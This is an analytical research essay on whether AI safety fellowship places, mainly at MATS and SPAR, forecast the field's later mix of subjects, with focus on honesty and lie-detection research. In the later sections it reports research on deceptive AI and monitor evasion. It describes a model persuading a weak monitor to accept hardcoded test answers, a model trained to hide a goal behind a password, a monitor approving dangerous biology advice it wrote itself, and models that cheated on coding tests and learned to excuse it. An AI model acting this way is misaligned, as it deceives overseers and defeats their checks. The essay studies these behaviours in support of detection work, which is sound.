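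Researchers can also change subject without changing employers. Entry figures don't count these moves because the researchers are already in the field, but the moves can have a large effect on the stock share. In the field of 690 researchers, a laboratory that moved ten of its existing researchers into honesty would raise honesty's share by about 1.4 percentage points, more than the 1.1 points gained from a whole year of new entrants. Such a move could happen within weeks, with no warning from fellowship lists. The lists might show it late, if the researchers began to offer honesty streams only after the move.

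To include these routes, an analyst could record where each person who recently joined the main honesty teams came from. This would give a rough value of *f* for honesty in particular and show how many people came from other subjects, which helps estimate *q*.

### Fellows who would have entered anyway

Some fellows would have become AI safety researchers without a fellowship. This matters a great deal to a funder who wants to know what additional honesty places would achieve, but not to someone who only wants to forecast the field's make-up, because these people enter the field either way.

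Most of the evidence on whether MATS made a difference to its alumni comes from their own judgments. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is weak evidence because it includes "possibly", and because respondents might have become researchers even without that publication. One of the alumni wrote that they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS.

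Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that applicants had poor alternatives to the program. In an online discussion, Kidd wrote that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants and turned away many proficient researchers and engineers who could not find anything better. Without programs like MATS, Kidd argued, junior researchers would have to get funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor replied to their emails. If so, an additional place could bring in someone who would otherwise have struggled to enter the field. But skilled applicants sometimes find another way in, and Kidd acknowledged that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one. Clay's dataset might help with an independent analysis, although Clay has not yet found a way to use it to estimate what fellows would have done otherwise.

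For honesty, the relevant alternative is often another subject rather than another field. A fellow who would otherwise have gone into interpretability can still be a gain for honesty, while one who was already set on lie detection may add nothing. A simple reading of the entry formula does not account for this. If a funder moves ten places from other subjects to honesty, and *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.05, the formula predicts ten times the difference, or 4.5 more honesty researchers, assuming all ten fellows stay in AI safety.

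That prediction treats the fellows as interchangeable, but people who choose an honesty stream are probably already more interested in honesty than other fellows. If they would have had a 30% chance (another assumed value) of ending up in honesty work even from another stream, the ten places would add only two honesty researchers. Comparing fellows who narrowly got into an honesty stream with applicants who ranked it equally highly but were placed elsewhere would help to separate the effect of the training from the interest they already had. MATS has the rankings needed, though it would probably have to combine several cohorts to find enough people.

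## Testing past allocations against the later field

MATS has trained fellows since late 2021, long enough to compare some of its early allocations with the later field. But it has published subject shares for only a few cohorts, and it has changed both what it counts and how it divides the subjects. The most detailed public headcount of the field also has problems. A quick comparison of the two can give almost any answer, so a proper test needs better data on both MATS and the field.

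### The MATS record

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Published subject shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Evaluations and demonstrations about 33%, mechanistic interpretability about 20% (of projects) |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | Interpretability 44%, evaluations and demonstrations 18%, oversight and control 17% (of fellows) |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | None |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 38 | Interpretability 23%, evaluations 22%, oversight and control 31% (of fellows) |
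| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | None |
| Winter 2026 | Not given | Not given | None |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | None |

The summer 2023 shares come from MATS's page for that cohort. For winter 2023-24, I found three different figures for interpretability, all describing the same 63 people. Rocket and colleagues report that 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability and that 37% of talks featured mechanistic interpretability. In the discussion below their report, Ryan Kidd put the share of fellows working on interpretability at 44%.

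Mechanistic interpretability rose from 20% of projects in summer 2023 to 37% in winter 2023-24, a large increase. Comparing the 20% with the 52% of winter presentations that were on interpretability would wrongly suggest that the field's share had more than doubled in half a year. Interpretability then fell from 44% of fellows to 23% in winter 2024-25. Comparing the 23% with the 52% of presentations would exaggerate that fall.

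Even those two figures aren't exactly comparable. Kidd sorted fellows by the agenda they were working on, while MATS later sorted them by their mentor's track. Governance had also become a track by winter 2024-25, which enlarged the total. Without the eight governance fellows, interpretability's share would be 26%, so the added track explains little of the drop.

MATS had planned and announced this decline in interpretability. Rocket and colleagues had also announced more work on evaluations and on oversight and control, and both areas had grown by winter 2024-25. Because the program had announced these changes, it matters little whether chance could explain the decline. The earlier formula for comparing two cohorts gives it a *z* of about 2.6, or 1.5 if fellows came in same-subject groups of three. Interpretability still had more would-be mentors than any other track, so researchers had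 not lost interest in it.

The cohorts without shares are harder to use. For summer 2024, MATS lists mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and governance as research areas, but doesn't say how many fellows each had. For summer 2025, it mentions only an "established five-track structure". MATS's *Winter 2026* page has no figures for fellows, mentors or subjects.

Lists of finished work could fill some of these gaps. Every summer 2025 fellow's project appeared in a poster session, and the project list that Michala, Filan and Kidd published for that cohort would be a good place to start. For several earlier cohorts, MATS lists papers and the fellows who worked on them. However, these lists overrepresent successful projects, and their dates are unreliable. Many papers by summer 2023 fellows are dated August 17, 2026, although one already had 244 citations by then. Measuring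 how long papers took to appear would require their original publication dates.

In 2026 the tracks stopped matching the areas a forecaster wants to compare. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, applicants for summer 2026 chose among Empirical, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory and Compute Infrastructure. Most interpretability, evaluations and control work now falls under Empirical. For autumn, MATS added a Biosecurity track and a Founding & Field-Building track for generalists who want to start new AI safety initiatives. Interpretability's share of all places could now fall just because MATS has started training people for other kinds of work.

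MATS's pages for past cohorts also describe tracks that did not exist at the time. The summer 2025 page lists Biosecurity among the current tracks, although that track began more than a year later. The summer 2024 page has a different list, which includes compute governance. An analyst using these pages could count biosecurity places in a cohort that had no such track, so the series needs copies of the pages saved when each cohort ran.

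None of the published shares is for honesty work, so a forecaster would have to build an honesty series from each cohort's stream descriptions and project lists.

### The 2025 headcount

For the field itself, the most useful public figures are in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed technical AI safety organizations, estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked at each, and gave each organization a category. One FTE is one person working full-time, or several part-time people whose hours add up to the same amount. The organizations still active in 2025 had 604 FTEs. (The printed total is 645, but the rows add up to 629, including 25 at three organizations that had closed.)

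Adding up the active organizations in each category gives these shares:

| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| All others | 99 | 16% |

These are categories of organizations, and an organization can work on many subjects. All 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability, although its researchers also supervise projects on control, lie detection and model welfare. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs all count as miscellaneous, even though McAleese lists its mechanistic interpretability team among the teams included. Depending on how one divides these 70 FTEs, interpretability could have from 82 to 152, or 14% to 25% of the field. At the lower end it would be smaller than evaluations.

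The figure for AI control is even less informative. It covers only the staff of two organizations that specialize in control, Redwood Research with 10 FTEs and Luthien with one. The number of people who work on control must be higher, because MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a pooled stream in which researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood offered projects on subjects that included control.

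The table has no category for honesty. It counts Owain Evans's group Truthful AI, with three FTEs, under the safety of large language models, and it includes the Anthropic team that works on lie detection among the 40 interpretability researchers without listing it separately. The table therefore can't give even a rough share for honesty.

The numbers for individual organizations are also uncertain. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what the article calls an "intuitive guess". A commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. On another copy of the article, a reader named missing organizations, and McAleese agreed to add them.

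Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 version, and suggested that the new count might be too low by 50 to 100%. This would follow if McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. But a change in method would alone raise the figures for earlier years. The 2022 version assumed that each organization began with one person and grew steadily, while the 2025 version assumes that each has had its current size since it was founded. Some undercounting seems likely, but the revisions are poor evidence of how much.

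The new method also makes it impossible to recover past shares from the table. It counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded, which McAleese agreed was probably too high. A 2022 share for interpretability calculated this way would mostly reflect when organizations were founded, since 57 of the 122 interpretability FTEs are at organizations founded in 2024.

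McAleese's table does not seem to have a 2026 edition. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates safety staffing at AI companies to compare it with their spending on more powerful systems, but this estimate cannot replace a count by subject.

A more promising source is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. Its contributors processed a year's alignment preprints and forum posts, and it has categories close to honesty. It estimates 10 to 50 FTEs for lie and deception detectors, and its *AI deception evals* page gives 30 to 80 for research showing that models can deceive. The detectors would have about 2% to 8% of the field, using McAleese's figure of 604.

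These ranges are too wide to show most changes. Lie detection could grow from 15 FTEs to 45 and stay within the same range. The boundary between the two categories is also a problem, because the lie-detector tests in *Liars' Bench* appear under deception evaluations. The contributors spent only about two hours on each entry. The reviews would be more useful as a source of papers to re-sort by a single rule than as a series of headcounts.

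### Comparing the two

The winter 2023-24 cohort finished its main program in March 2024 and its extension that July, so many of its fellows could have been in jobs by the time of McAleese's count. Interpretability had 44% of those fellows and 20% of the field, so the places appear to have overstated its share by about a factor of two. Evaluations had 18% of the fellows and 17% of the field, so the places appear to have been an accurate forecast for that area.

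Using a different cohort changes the result. Mechanistic interpretability had about 20% of the summer 2023 projects, which almost exactly matches its share of the field. Interpretability had 23% of fellows in winter 2024-25, which is also close. These two cohorts suggest that places predict the field, but the one between them suggests the opposite, so someone could pick a cohort to support either conclusion.

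Neither result would be a real test, because fellows are new entrants and the headcount covers everyone in the field. The winter 2023-24 cohort had about 28 interpretability fellows. Even if all of them had stayed in interpretability, they would have been less than 5% of the field and less than a quarter of its interpretability researchers.

The comparison does show that one cohort's shares are no substitute for the field's. It also indicates how small an effect a test would have to detect. When MATS reduced interpretability, the number of interpretability fellows fell from about 28 to 18. That drop of ten people is about 8% of McAleese's interpretability total, and the uncertainty about Anthropic alone is up to four times as large. MATS's decision therefore could not have been detected in the headcount, even if every fellow had gone straight into a job.

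### A better test

A better test would be whether a forecast based on fellowship places is more accurate than one that ignores them. The simplest forecast that ignores them is that each area will keep its present share of the field, which is hard to beat because most researchers do not change subject in any given year. Without this comparison, a forecast based on places could look accurate merely because large areas tend to get many places and also tend to stay large.

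Coders should first code every cohort by one rule, using the three levels for honesty and equally strict criteria for the other areas. They should read only what MATS published before the cohort began, because seeing the fellows' later papers might lead them to classify a vague stream by how it turned out. Pooled streams should stay in the data as unassigned places, since a forecaster at the time would not have known how to assign them.

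The next step is to measure the size of the field just before MATS announced the places, then again one year and two years after the cohort ended. Papers and jobs would both work as measures, but each needs some care.

Papers are easier to collect, but some of them will be the fellows' own projects. Fellowship places in honesty would then predict honesty papers in part because fellows wrote some of those papers. The analyst should count papers both with and without those projects, and the count without them is the better test. Researchers in different areas also publish in different places. Much AI control research appears in reports and blog posts, so a count of conference papers would understate it. If the count misses a similar fraction every year, it can still show whether control is growing, but control's size relative to interpretability will be wrong.

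Job counts are closer to what a funder wants to know. The analyst would record who joined the main research teams each year and classify them by their own work, so that everyone at Anthropic isn't counted under interpretability. The number of new hires would also respond to a change in fellowship places sooner than the total number of staff would.

The forecast itself can be simple. Let *x* be an area's share of the field just before the places are announced, and *s* its share of the places. The forecast for two years later is

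*x* + *b*(*s* − *x*)

where *b* is how far the field tends to move toward the mix of places. If *b* is zero, this is the forecast of no change. The analyst should estimate *b* from earlier cohorts and then use it on a later one. Choosing the *b* that best fits the cohort being tested would make places look more useful than they are.

Suppose earlier cohorts gave a *b* of 0.2. With invented figures for four areas, the test might come out like this:

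| Area | Field share before | Share of places | Field share two years later | Forecast using places | Error using places | Error assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 20% | 40% | 23% | 24.0% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 17% | 20% | 19% | 17.6% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| AI control | 5% | 12% | 6% | 6.4% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Honesty | 3% | 2% | 5% | 2.8% | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Forecasts based on fellowship places have an average error of 1.25 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for forecasts that assume no change. But using places makes the forecast slightly worse for honesty, which grew despite having few places. A funder interested in honesty should therefore ask for the error in that area, since accurate forecasts for interpretability alone could produce a good average.

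A forecast based on places should also have to beat one based on recent growth. An area that gained two percentage points last year may well gain two more, whether or not any program trains people in it. If the growth forecast is just as accurate, counting places adds nothing to counting papers.

For a fair comparison, each forecast should use only information that was available when MATS announced the places. The latest papers at that point would describe work started a year or more earlier. Places might therefore give the better forecast because they are more recent, even if they are a less accurate measure, and that recency would be useful to a funder.

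There are too few cohorts for a precise answer. Eight cohorts and four areas would give 32 comparisons, but these would not be independent. When one area's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall, and many mentors return, as seven did in winter 2023-24. Since MATS moved to three cohorts a year, the two-year periods for successive cohorts also overlap almost completely. The test could show that places predict the later field much better or much worse than a forecast of no change, but it probably could not distinguish a small improvement from luck.

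Other programs would add data, though SPAR's lists are not fully independent of MATS's. Before MATS's winter 2027 cohort begins, an analyst could also collect better data by saving the stream descriptions, sorting them into categories, and publishing a forecast for 2029. The analyst would then have set the categories before knowing the result, so they could not have been chosen to fit it.

### Why places and jobs might move together

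Even if past fellowship places predict how many researchers later work on honesty, they might not influence that number. A funder who added honesty places would then get few extra honesty researchers.

AI companies' priorities may determine both the number of fellowship places and the number of research jobs that follow. A company that decides to expand its lie-detection work might offer mentors in the spring and advertise jobs the following year. The places would come before the jobs, but the decision would have caused both. The summer 2026 pooled stream connected places and jobs directly. According to MATS, its fellows often go on to work for organizations like the ones whose researchers proposed the projects.

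Kidd and a commenter discussed the same problem after the winter 2023-24 cohort, when a survey of 23 fellows found that they most wanted to meet Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at a career fair. Kidd said this was because these companies had leading teams in the subjects most of the fellows were studying. The commenter, who worked in AI policy, suspected that people also chose subjects because they wanted to work at those companies. If so, a fellow might take an interpretability place as much to work for a particular employer as to study the subject, and might change subject when that employer changed its priorities.

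The analyst could test this explanation by adding to the forecast the number of job openings the companies had when the places were allocated. If *b* then fell to nearly zero, the places would only have reflected the companies' existing plans, and extra honesty places would create few jobs. Funders could have a similar effect by paying for both the fellowships and the organizations that hire from them, so the analyst should also record grants by subject.

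Another possibility is that streams follow published results, as seems to have happened with sparse autoencoders, an interpretability technique. In winter 2023-24, Neel Nanda taught the technique to prospective fellows, who also read *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper on the subject. MATS's page for summer 2024 lists at least three papers about sparse autoencoders.

One of the influential early papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, is on MATS's list of work by summer 2023 fellows, so an earlier cohort had helped produce the results that later cohorts followed. An analyst who looked only at summer 2024 would conclude that the papers came before the fellowship places, but starting a year earlier might reverse that conclusion.

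Fellowship places more clearly came after the jobs in governance. For summer 2023, MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested in mentoring. It later approached 25 more, and seven expressed interest. MATS did not have several governance mentors until summer 2024, after the UK government had opened its AI Security Institute. A forecast based on MATS places would have missed the growth of governance while it was happening.

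The analyst can test whether places predict later papers after controlling for earlier papers, and whether papers predict later places after controlling for earlier places. If only papers predict later places, streams are following the field. If each predicts the other, there is probably a loop like the one with sparse autoencoders. Even a clear order would not prove cause, because a company's plans can affect places first and papers later.

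The remaining possibility, that programs themselves change the field, is easier to believe now than when MATS's executives worried about it in winter 2023-24. MATS had trained roughly 310 people by the end of summer 2024, and it reports that 80% of its pre-2025 graduates work directly in AI safety or security. That would be about 250 people, equal to two-fifths of the technical researchers McAleese counted, or a little over a fifth of the 1,100 people in the technical and non-technical counts combined. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, and a fuller headcount would lower both fractions. Still, a program that trained so many of a field's researchers could plausibly have affected what they study.

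Alumni who start organizations also create jobs for other people. MATS names Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex among the organizations its alumni have founded, and a summer 2024 fellow co-founded Decode Research. In McAleese's table, these four organizations have 12 of the 122 interpretability FTEs and 19 of the 100 evaluations FTEs. All 19 are at Apollo, whose founder had published on interpretability while at MATS. A fellowship place in one area can therefore add researchers to another, where an analyst who checks only the first area would miss them.

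MATS's decision to reduce interpretability is the best opportunity in the published record to separate these explanations, because each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should have happened after the cut |
|---|---|
| Companies' priorities determine both places and jobs | Companies kept hiring interpretability researchers at their planned rate and found them elsewhere |
| Streams follow published results | Interpretability was already losing ground in papers before MATS cut its places |
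| Programs change the field | Fewer new researchers entered interpretability from 2025 onward, mainly because fewer came through MATS |

To use this evidence, an analyst would have to trace new hires, since a change of ten fellows would be too small to see in a count of the whole field. The cut was also not random. MATS thought interpretability was overrepresented, and the advisors who helped choose the next mentors may have noticed a change in the field before it appeared in papers. In that case, interpretability might have declined even if MATS had kept the places.

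Close decisions about which mentors to accept would be better evidence. For winter 2024-25, an analyst could compare mentors rated just above MATS's usual cutoff of 7 with rejected mentors just below it, and see whose research agendas attracted more people over the next two years. If the accepted mentors' agendas grew faster, the places probably helped, but if the two groups did equally well, MATS was probably not causing much of the growth. The comparison would need several cohorts and access to MATS's private ratings, and the analyst would have to find out whether rejected mentors had taken fellows through another program.

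Comparing programs that emphasize different subjects would require less private information. In 2024, according to the same commenter, two-thirds of ERA's fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance, while MATS had only a few governance mentors. Two years later, alumni of the two programs with similar backgrounds should have moved toward similar jobs if employers' priorities determined where they ended up, but should still differ if training mattered more. The people who chose ERA may have preferred governance from the start, so applicants with offers from both programs would be the most informative cases.

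## Whether a small share means too few researchers

Only one of the 137 projects on SPAR's spring 2026 list was honesty work by the strict count. The list is weak evidence that few people are entering honesty research. A funder can infer almost nothing from it about whether fewer are entering than the problem needs, or whether the next fellowship place should go to honesty.

### Few, too few, and the next place

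To show that few people are entering the field, an analyst needs the number of entrants as well as their share. Two percent of 1,000 new researchers is 20 people, twice as many as 10% of 100. The number also has to include people who enter by routes other than fellowships. The lie-detection competition *Aletheia's Quest* suggests that there are quite a few. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that competed, reports that 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector, while nine other teams had built the datasets. Two researchers worked on EleutherAI's entry, so if the other teams were about that size, the 19 teams had around 38 people. *Shallow Review* estimates that all of lie detection has 10 to 50 full-time equivalents. Most of the competitors probably spent only a month on it, but a funder could recruit from them without training anyone from scratch.

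To show that *too few* researchers are entering, someone has to estimate how many the problem needs. No public estimate seems to exist, but an analyst could build one from a list of open problems. For example, at a FAR.AI workshop of about 25 researchers in February 2026, one group ranked about 30 ideas for testing lie detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) lists the four that the group endorsed. If each took four people a year (an invented figure), the four would need 16 people. That is more than the whole area has at the low end of Shallow Review's range, and less than a third of the area's researchers at the high end. An analyst would need a more accurate headcount to judge whether 16 was too many to ask for.

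A funder deciding where the next place should go has to compare it with other uses of the money. In 2024 MATS estimated that one more fellow would cost $24,400. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call for new datasets for the competition, offered each successful team up to $27,000: a $10,000 stipend, $2,000 in computing and $15,000 on delivery. Even if honesty has too few researchers, the dataset could be the better purchase, because it can help everyone who builds detectors, while a place trains one researcher. The same money could also pay for a fellow in evaluations or AI control, so the funder needs some idea of what that fellow would achieve.

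### The case for more people

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by FAR.AI's deception team, makes the fullest argument for expanding white-box work on honesty. White-box methods read a model's internal activity, while black-box methods use only what the model writes. The team worries that a model could become misaligned, deceive the people testing it, and then cause harm after release. A reliable lie detector would catch the deception during testing, so developers could correct the fault and test again instead of having to get the model right the first time.

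The usual way to look for deception today is to have a second, trusted model read the first model's output. The FAR.AI team sees three weaknesses in this. First, a monitor strong enough to supervise a powerful model may not be trustworthy. One of the team's models judged nearly everything accurately but always approved dangerous biological advice that it had written itself. Second, a trustworthy monitor may be too weak. Another model persuaded a small monitor to accept code that just hardcoded the answer to a test. Third, the output may contain no evidence of deception. To show this, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal unless someone gave it a password.

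The team argues that a model needs a consistent internal record of the truth to keep up a complicated lie, and that a detector could read this record. A simple probe would also have no goals of its own and could not collude with the model. But the team concedes that a probe can pick out the wrong signal and fail on new kinds of lie, and that a text monitor may generalize better because it starts with broad knowledge of the world.

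This is a good argument that the problem matters, but a weaker one for more fellowship places. The demonstrations show that text monitors can fail on models built to make them fail, but they don't measure how often monitors would fail in practice. FAR.AI also works on white-box detection, so it has an interest in the area's growth. The work it proposes might need larger datasets or better access to models more than people.

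Funders have offered money for work on honesty and lie detection. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, ran a call for proposals until May 26, 2026, offering $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years on detecting deceptive behavior in language models or steering models away from it. It said that signs of progress could lead to a much larger investment. FAR.AI offered to fund datasets on its workshop's priority list. At MATS's 2024 price, the smallest Schmidt award would pay for about 12 fellowship places. These offers show that funders think the area has too little money, but established researchers could take all the new funding without any newcomers entering the field.

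### What the competition found

The competition's organizers wanted to know how much lie detection improves with access to a model's internals. In July 2026, teams built detectors for three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions that the organizers had fine-tuned to lie in different styles. Black-box detectors could use a conversation, the suspect model's answers to further questions, and the judgments of a much smaller trusted model. White-box detectors could also use the suspect model's internal activity.

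EleutherAI's black-box detector ran the judge four times. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote that reply as a list of factual claims, removing tone and padding. Finally, it classified the reply as honest or deceptive twice, with the two options in reverse order the second time to cancel any preference for the option listed first. For the white-box track, EleutherAI kept this method and added the suspect's own verdict on its conversation, read from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". EleutherAI also used one probe, but only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no claims to check.

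The public leaderboard used two datasets, Iris and Notus. As before, a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' text-only judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organizers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

EleutherAI wrote that black-box monitoring "went much further than we expected." On the last day another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI with scores of about 0.95 on the black-box track and 0.97 on the white-box track. The gap between the two tracks was similarly small.

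The gap is larger when a detector has to make a yes-or-no decision. EleutherAI's black-box detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 83%, and its white-box detector reached 89%. That is about a third fewer errors, which would matter to anyone using the detector. Most of the white-box entry was still the black-box method, so the comparison shows how much internals added to a good text monitor, but not how well they would work alone.

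EleutherAI is also cautious about the datasets. The organizers' judge had nearly solved Iris before the competition began, and most of the lies concerned facts that another model could check. Separately, EleutherAI gave a Google model 60 trivia questions that it reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie only for the questions the model could answer. The text didn't show which replies were lies, but three judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. The small judge's own ability to answer a question predicted the lies even better, at about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own ability to answer each question to estimate whether the Google model could answer it.

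That trick should stop working when the suspect knows much more than its judge, the situation FAR.AI worries about. The competition also didn't cover an agent that misleads people by leaving things out of a long report. EleutherAI itself doubts that anyone can detect lies robustly without looking at model internals.

The final ranking used ten hidden datasets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compare their own detectors with the white-box entries on eight of them. The top entry, which scored the suspect model's own judgement of its conversation, averaged 0.868, well below the best leaderboard scores. No entry scored above 0.61 on the hardest dataset, named for the hidden-role game Blood on the Clocktower. A conventional probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained averaged 0.784, which would have placed fifth among 30 entries. Probes were therefore useful, although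 asking the model about itself worked better.

Other results suggest that a probe's training matters a lot. All five probes that EleutherAI tested after the competition ranked honest answers above lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 conversations from 28 families of data. On models with hidden goals, it had a median score of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the best probe in *Did you lie?* (2026), which was trained on a model's answers about which countries cities are in. The probe designs and the models tested also differed, so the variety of the data may explain only part of the improvement. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that access to one hidden layer of a model was crucial for detecting lies, but that access to more layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

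### Which honesty work is short of people

Given these results, building another text monitor for factual lies would be a poor use of a fellowship place. Two researchers with coding agents built and tested about 290 detector variants in a month, and the best ones nearly solved the easier dataset. Work on lies that a judge cannot check has produced much less.

Good test data seems to be the most serious shortage. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need because they cannot confidently label a model's behavior as deceptive or honest. Participants in the FAR.AI workshop similarly agreed, almost unanimously, that researchers should explain in each study how they know when a model is lying. The group that ranked datasets thought that transcripts of models told to lie were too easy to be informative.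 It preferred contests in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another tries to catch it. It also endorsed social deception games, the kind of setting where the competition's detectors did worst.

Another gap is research on what happens when developers train a model against a lie detector. *The Deception Problem* describes a FAR.AI experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tests came to treat the cheating as honest, and penalizing them for setting off a detector could teach them to write convincing excuses. The models stayed honest when the penalty was high enough and there was a limit on how far training could move them from an honest starting point. Nine of 16 voters at the workshop opposed making this kind of test either a requirement or a desirable extra for papers on detection. They reasonably considered it a large research question of its own,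 but this means that people who build detectors will often leave it to someone else.

A strict count treats all of this work alike, so ten places for text monitors would look better than four for datasets and training experiments, even though the four might do more for the area. The coder should also record what each strict project would produce, such as a text monitor, a white-box detector, a dataset or a method of training for honesty. SPAR's one strict project tests honesty training, so the spring list had no strict places for building detectors or datasets.

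Building a dataset of lies is close to what evaluations fellows already do, and interpretability fellows are suited to making probes generalize. A funder might fill these gaps sooner by persuading people in those areas to switch to honesty research than by adding honesty places for newcomers.

### Whether there are mentors

Extra places also need mentors. Four figures would show what limits the number of honesty places: how many honesty researchers apply to mentor, how many the program accepts, how many fellows those mentors ask for, and how many they get.

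| What the figures show | Likely constraint | What a funder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Few apply to mentor, and the program accepts most of them | Mentors | Pay researchers for supervision time, or help junior ones become mentors |
| Many apply, and the program rejects most of them | Selection | Ask why, or support the rejected mentors through another program |
| Accepted mentors ask for more fellows than they get | Money for places | Pay for more places |
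| Accepted mentors leave places empty | Suitable applicants | Advertise, or fund preparatory training |

No program publishes all four figures for honesty, but there are some hints that experienced mentors are scarce. The five people Shallow Review names under lie detection include Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda, who already mentor at MATS, and Sharan Maiya, a doctoral student. Both scientific leads of *Aletheia's Quest* were also doctoral researchers. SPAR looks for mentors at about that level, but MATS's advisors might rate doctoral researchers below senior applicants from other areas. A list of five names is weak evidence, though, and the application figures would be better evidence.

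Advisors may have had a good reason to reject an honesty researcher, such as a proposal to build another detector for lies that are easy to catch. Before paying a program to accept more honesty researchers, the funder would need to know why applicants were rejected as well as how many.

### How acting on the count can spoil it

A count of fellowship places for honesty research is more reliable when nobody gains from being counted. If a funder announces money for honesty research because the count is low, mentors have a reason to make their projects look like honesty work. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target.

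The Schmidt Sciences call shows how the incentive could arise, though there is no evidence that anyone has relabeled a project because of it. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* page describes the program as support for interpretability, with a special focus on deception, but the call excluded interpretability work with no clear application to deceptive behavior. For instance, it excluded research on how to train sparse autoencoders unless the researchers also tested the effect on monitoring or steering models. An interpretability researcher could have qualified by adding such a test to an otherwise unchanged project, and someone who had always worked on lie detection had a reason to call the work interpretability. Counting projects by label would then miss honesty work, and searching for the word "deception" would overcount it.

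Funders' definitions can also inflate the count. Schmidt Sciences counted excessive agreeableness, overly persuasive language and misplaced confidence as deceptive when the model knows they are misleading. Someone who classified projects by this definition would count many more than someone who looked only for statements that contradict a model's beliefs.

Coding full descriptions makes relabeling harder because the strict level depends on a project's purpose. The earlier invented cohort had 4 strict places and 30 broad ones, 10% of which would turn into strict projects. If a funder then announced a grant for honesty, and mentors with 20 other places added a sentence about deception to their descriptions, the broad count would rise to 50 but the strict count would stay at 4. A forecaster who still used the 10% rate would expect 5 strict projects from the broad places instead of 3, although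 nobody's work had changed.

Mentors can rewrite a project's aims too, so descriptions only partly guard against relabeling. An analyst should compare a mentor's new text with last year's, then check what the fellows produced. If the broad count rises after a funding call but the fraction that becomes strict projects falls, relabeling is a likely cause. If the count rises and the fraction stays steady, the money has probably changed what people study, as the funder intended. Paying for finished work, as Cadenza Labs did with part of its dataset money, also reduces the incentive to relabel.

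The count can mislead even if every mentor is candid. If a funder pays for ten honesty places, next year's count will be ten higher, and others could mistake the rise for growing interest among researchers. Analysts should report these places separately. Several funders can also respond to the same low number without knowing about one another. SPAR announced its spring 2026 round in December 2025, before Cadenza Labs, Schmidt Sciences and FAR.AI made their offers. A funder who relied on SPAR's list today would be responding to a shortage that those three had already started to address.
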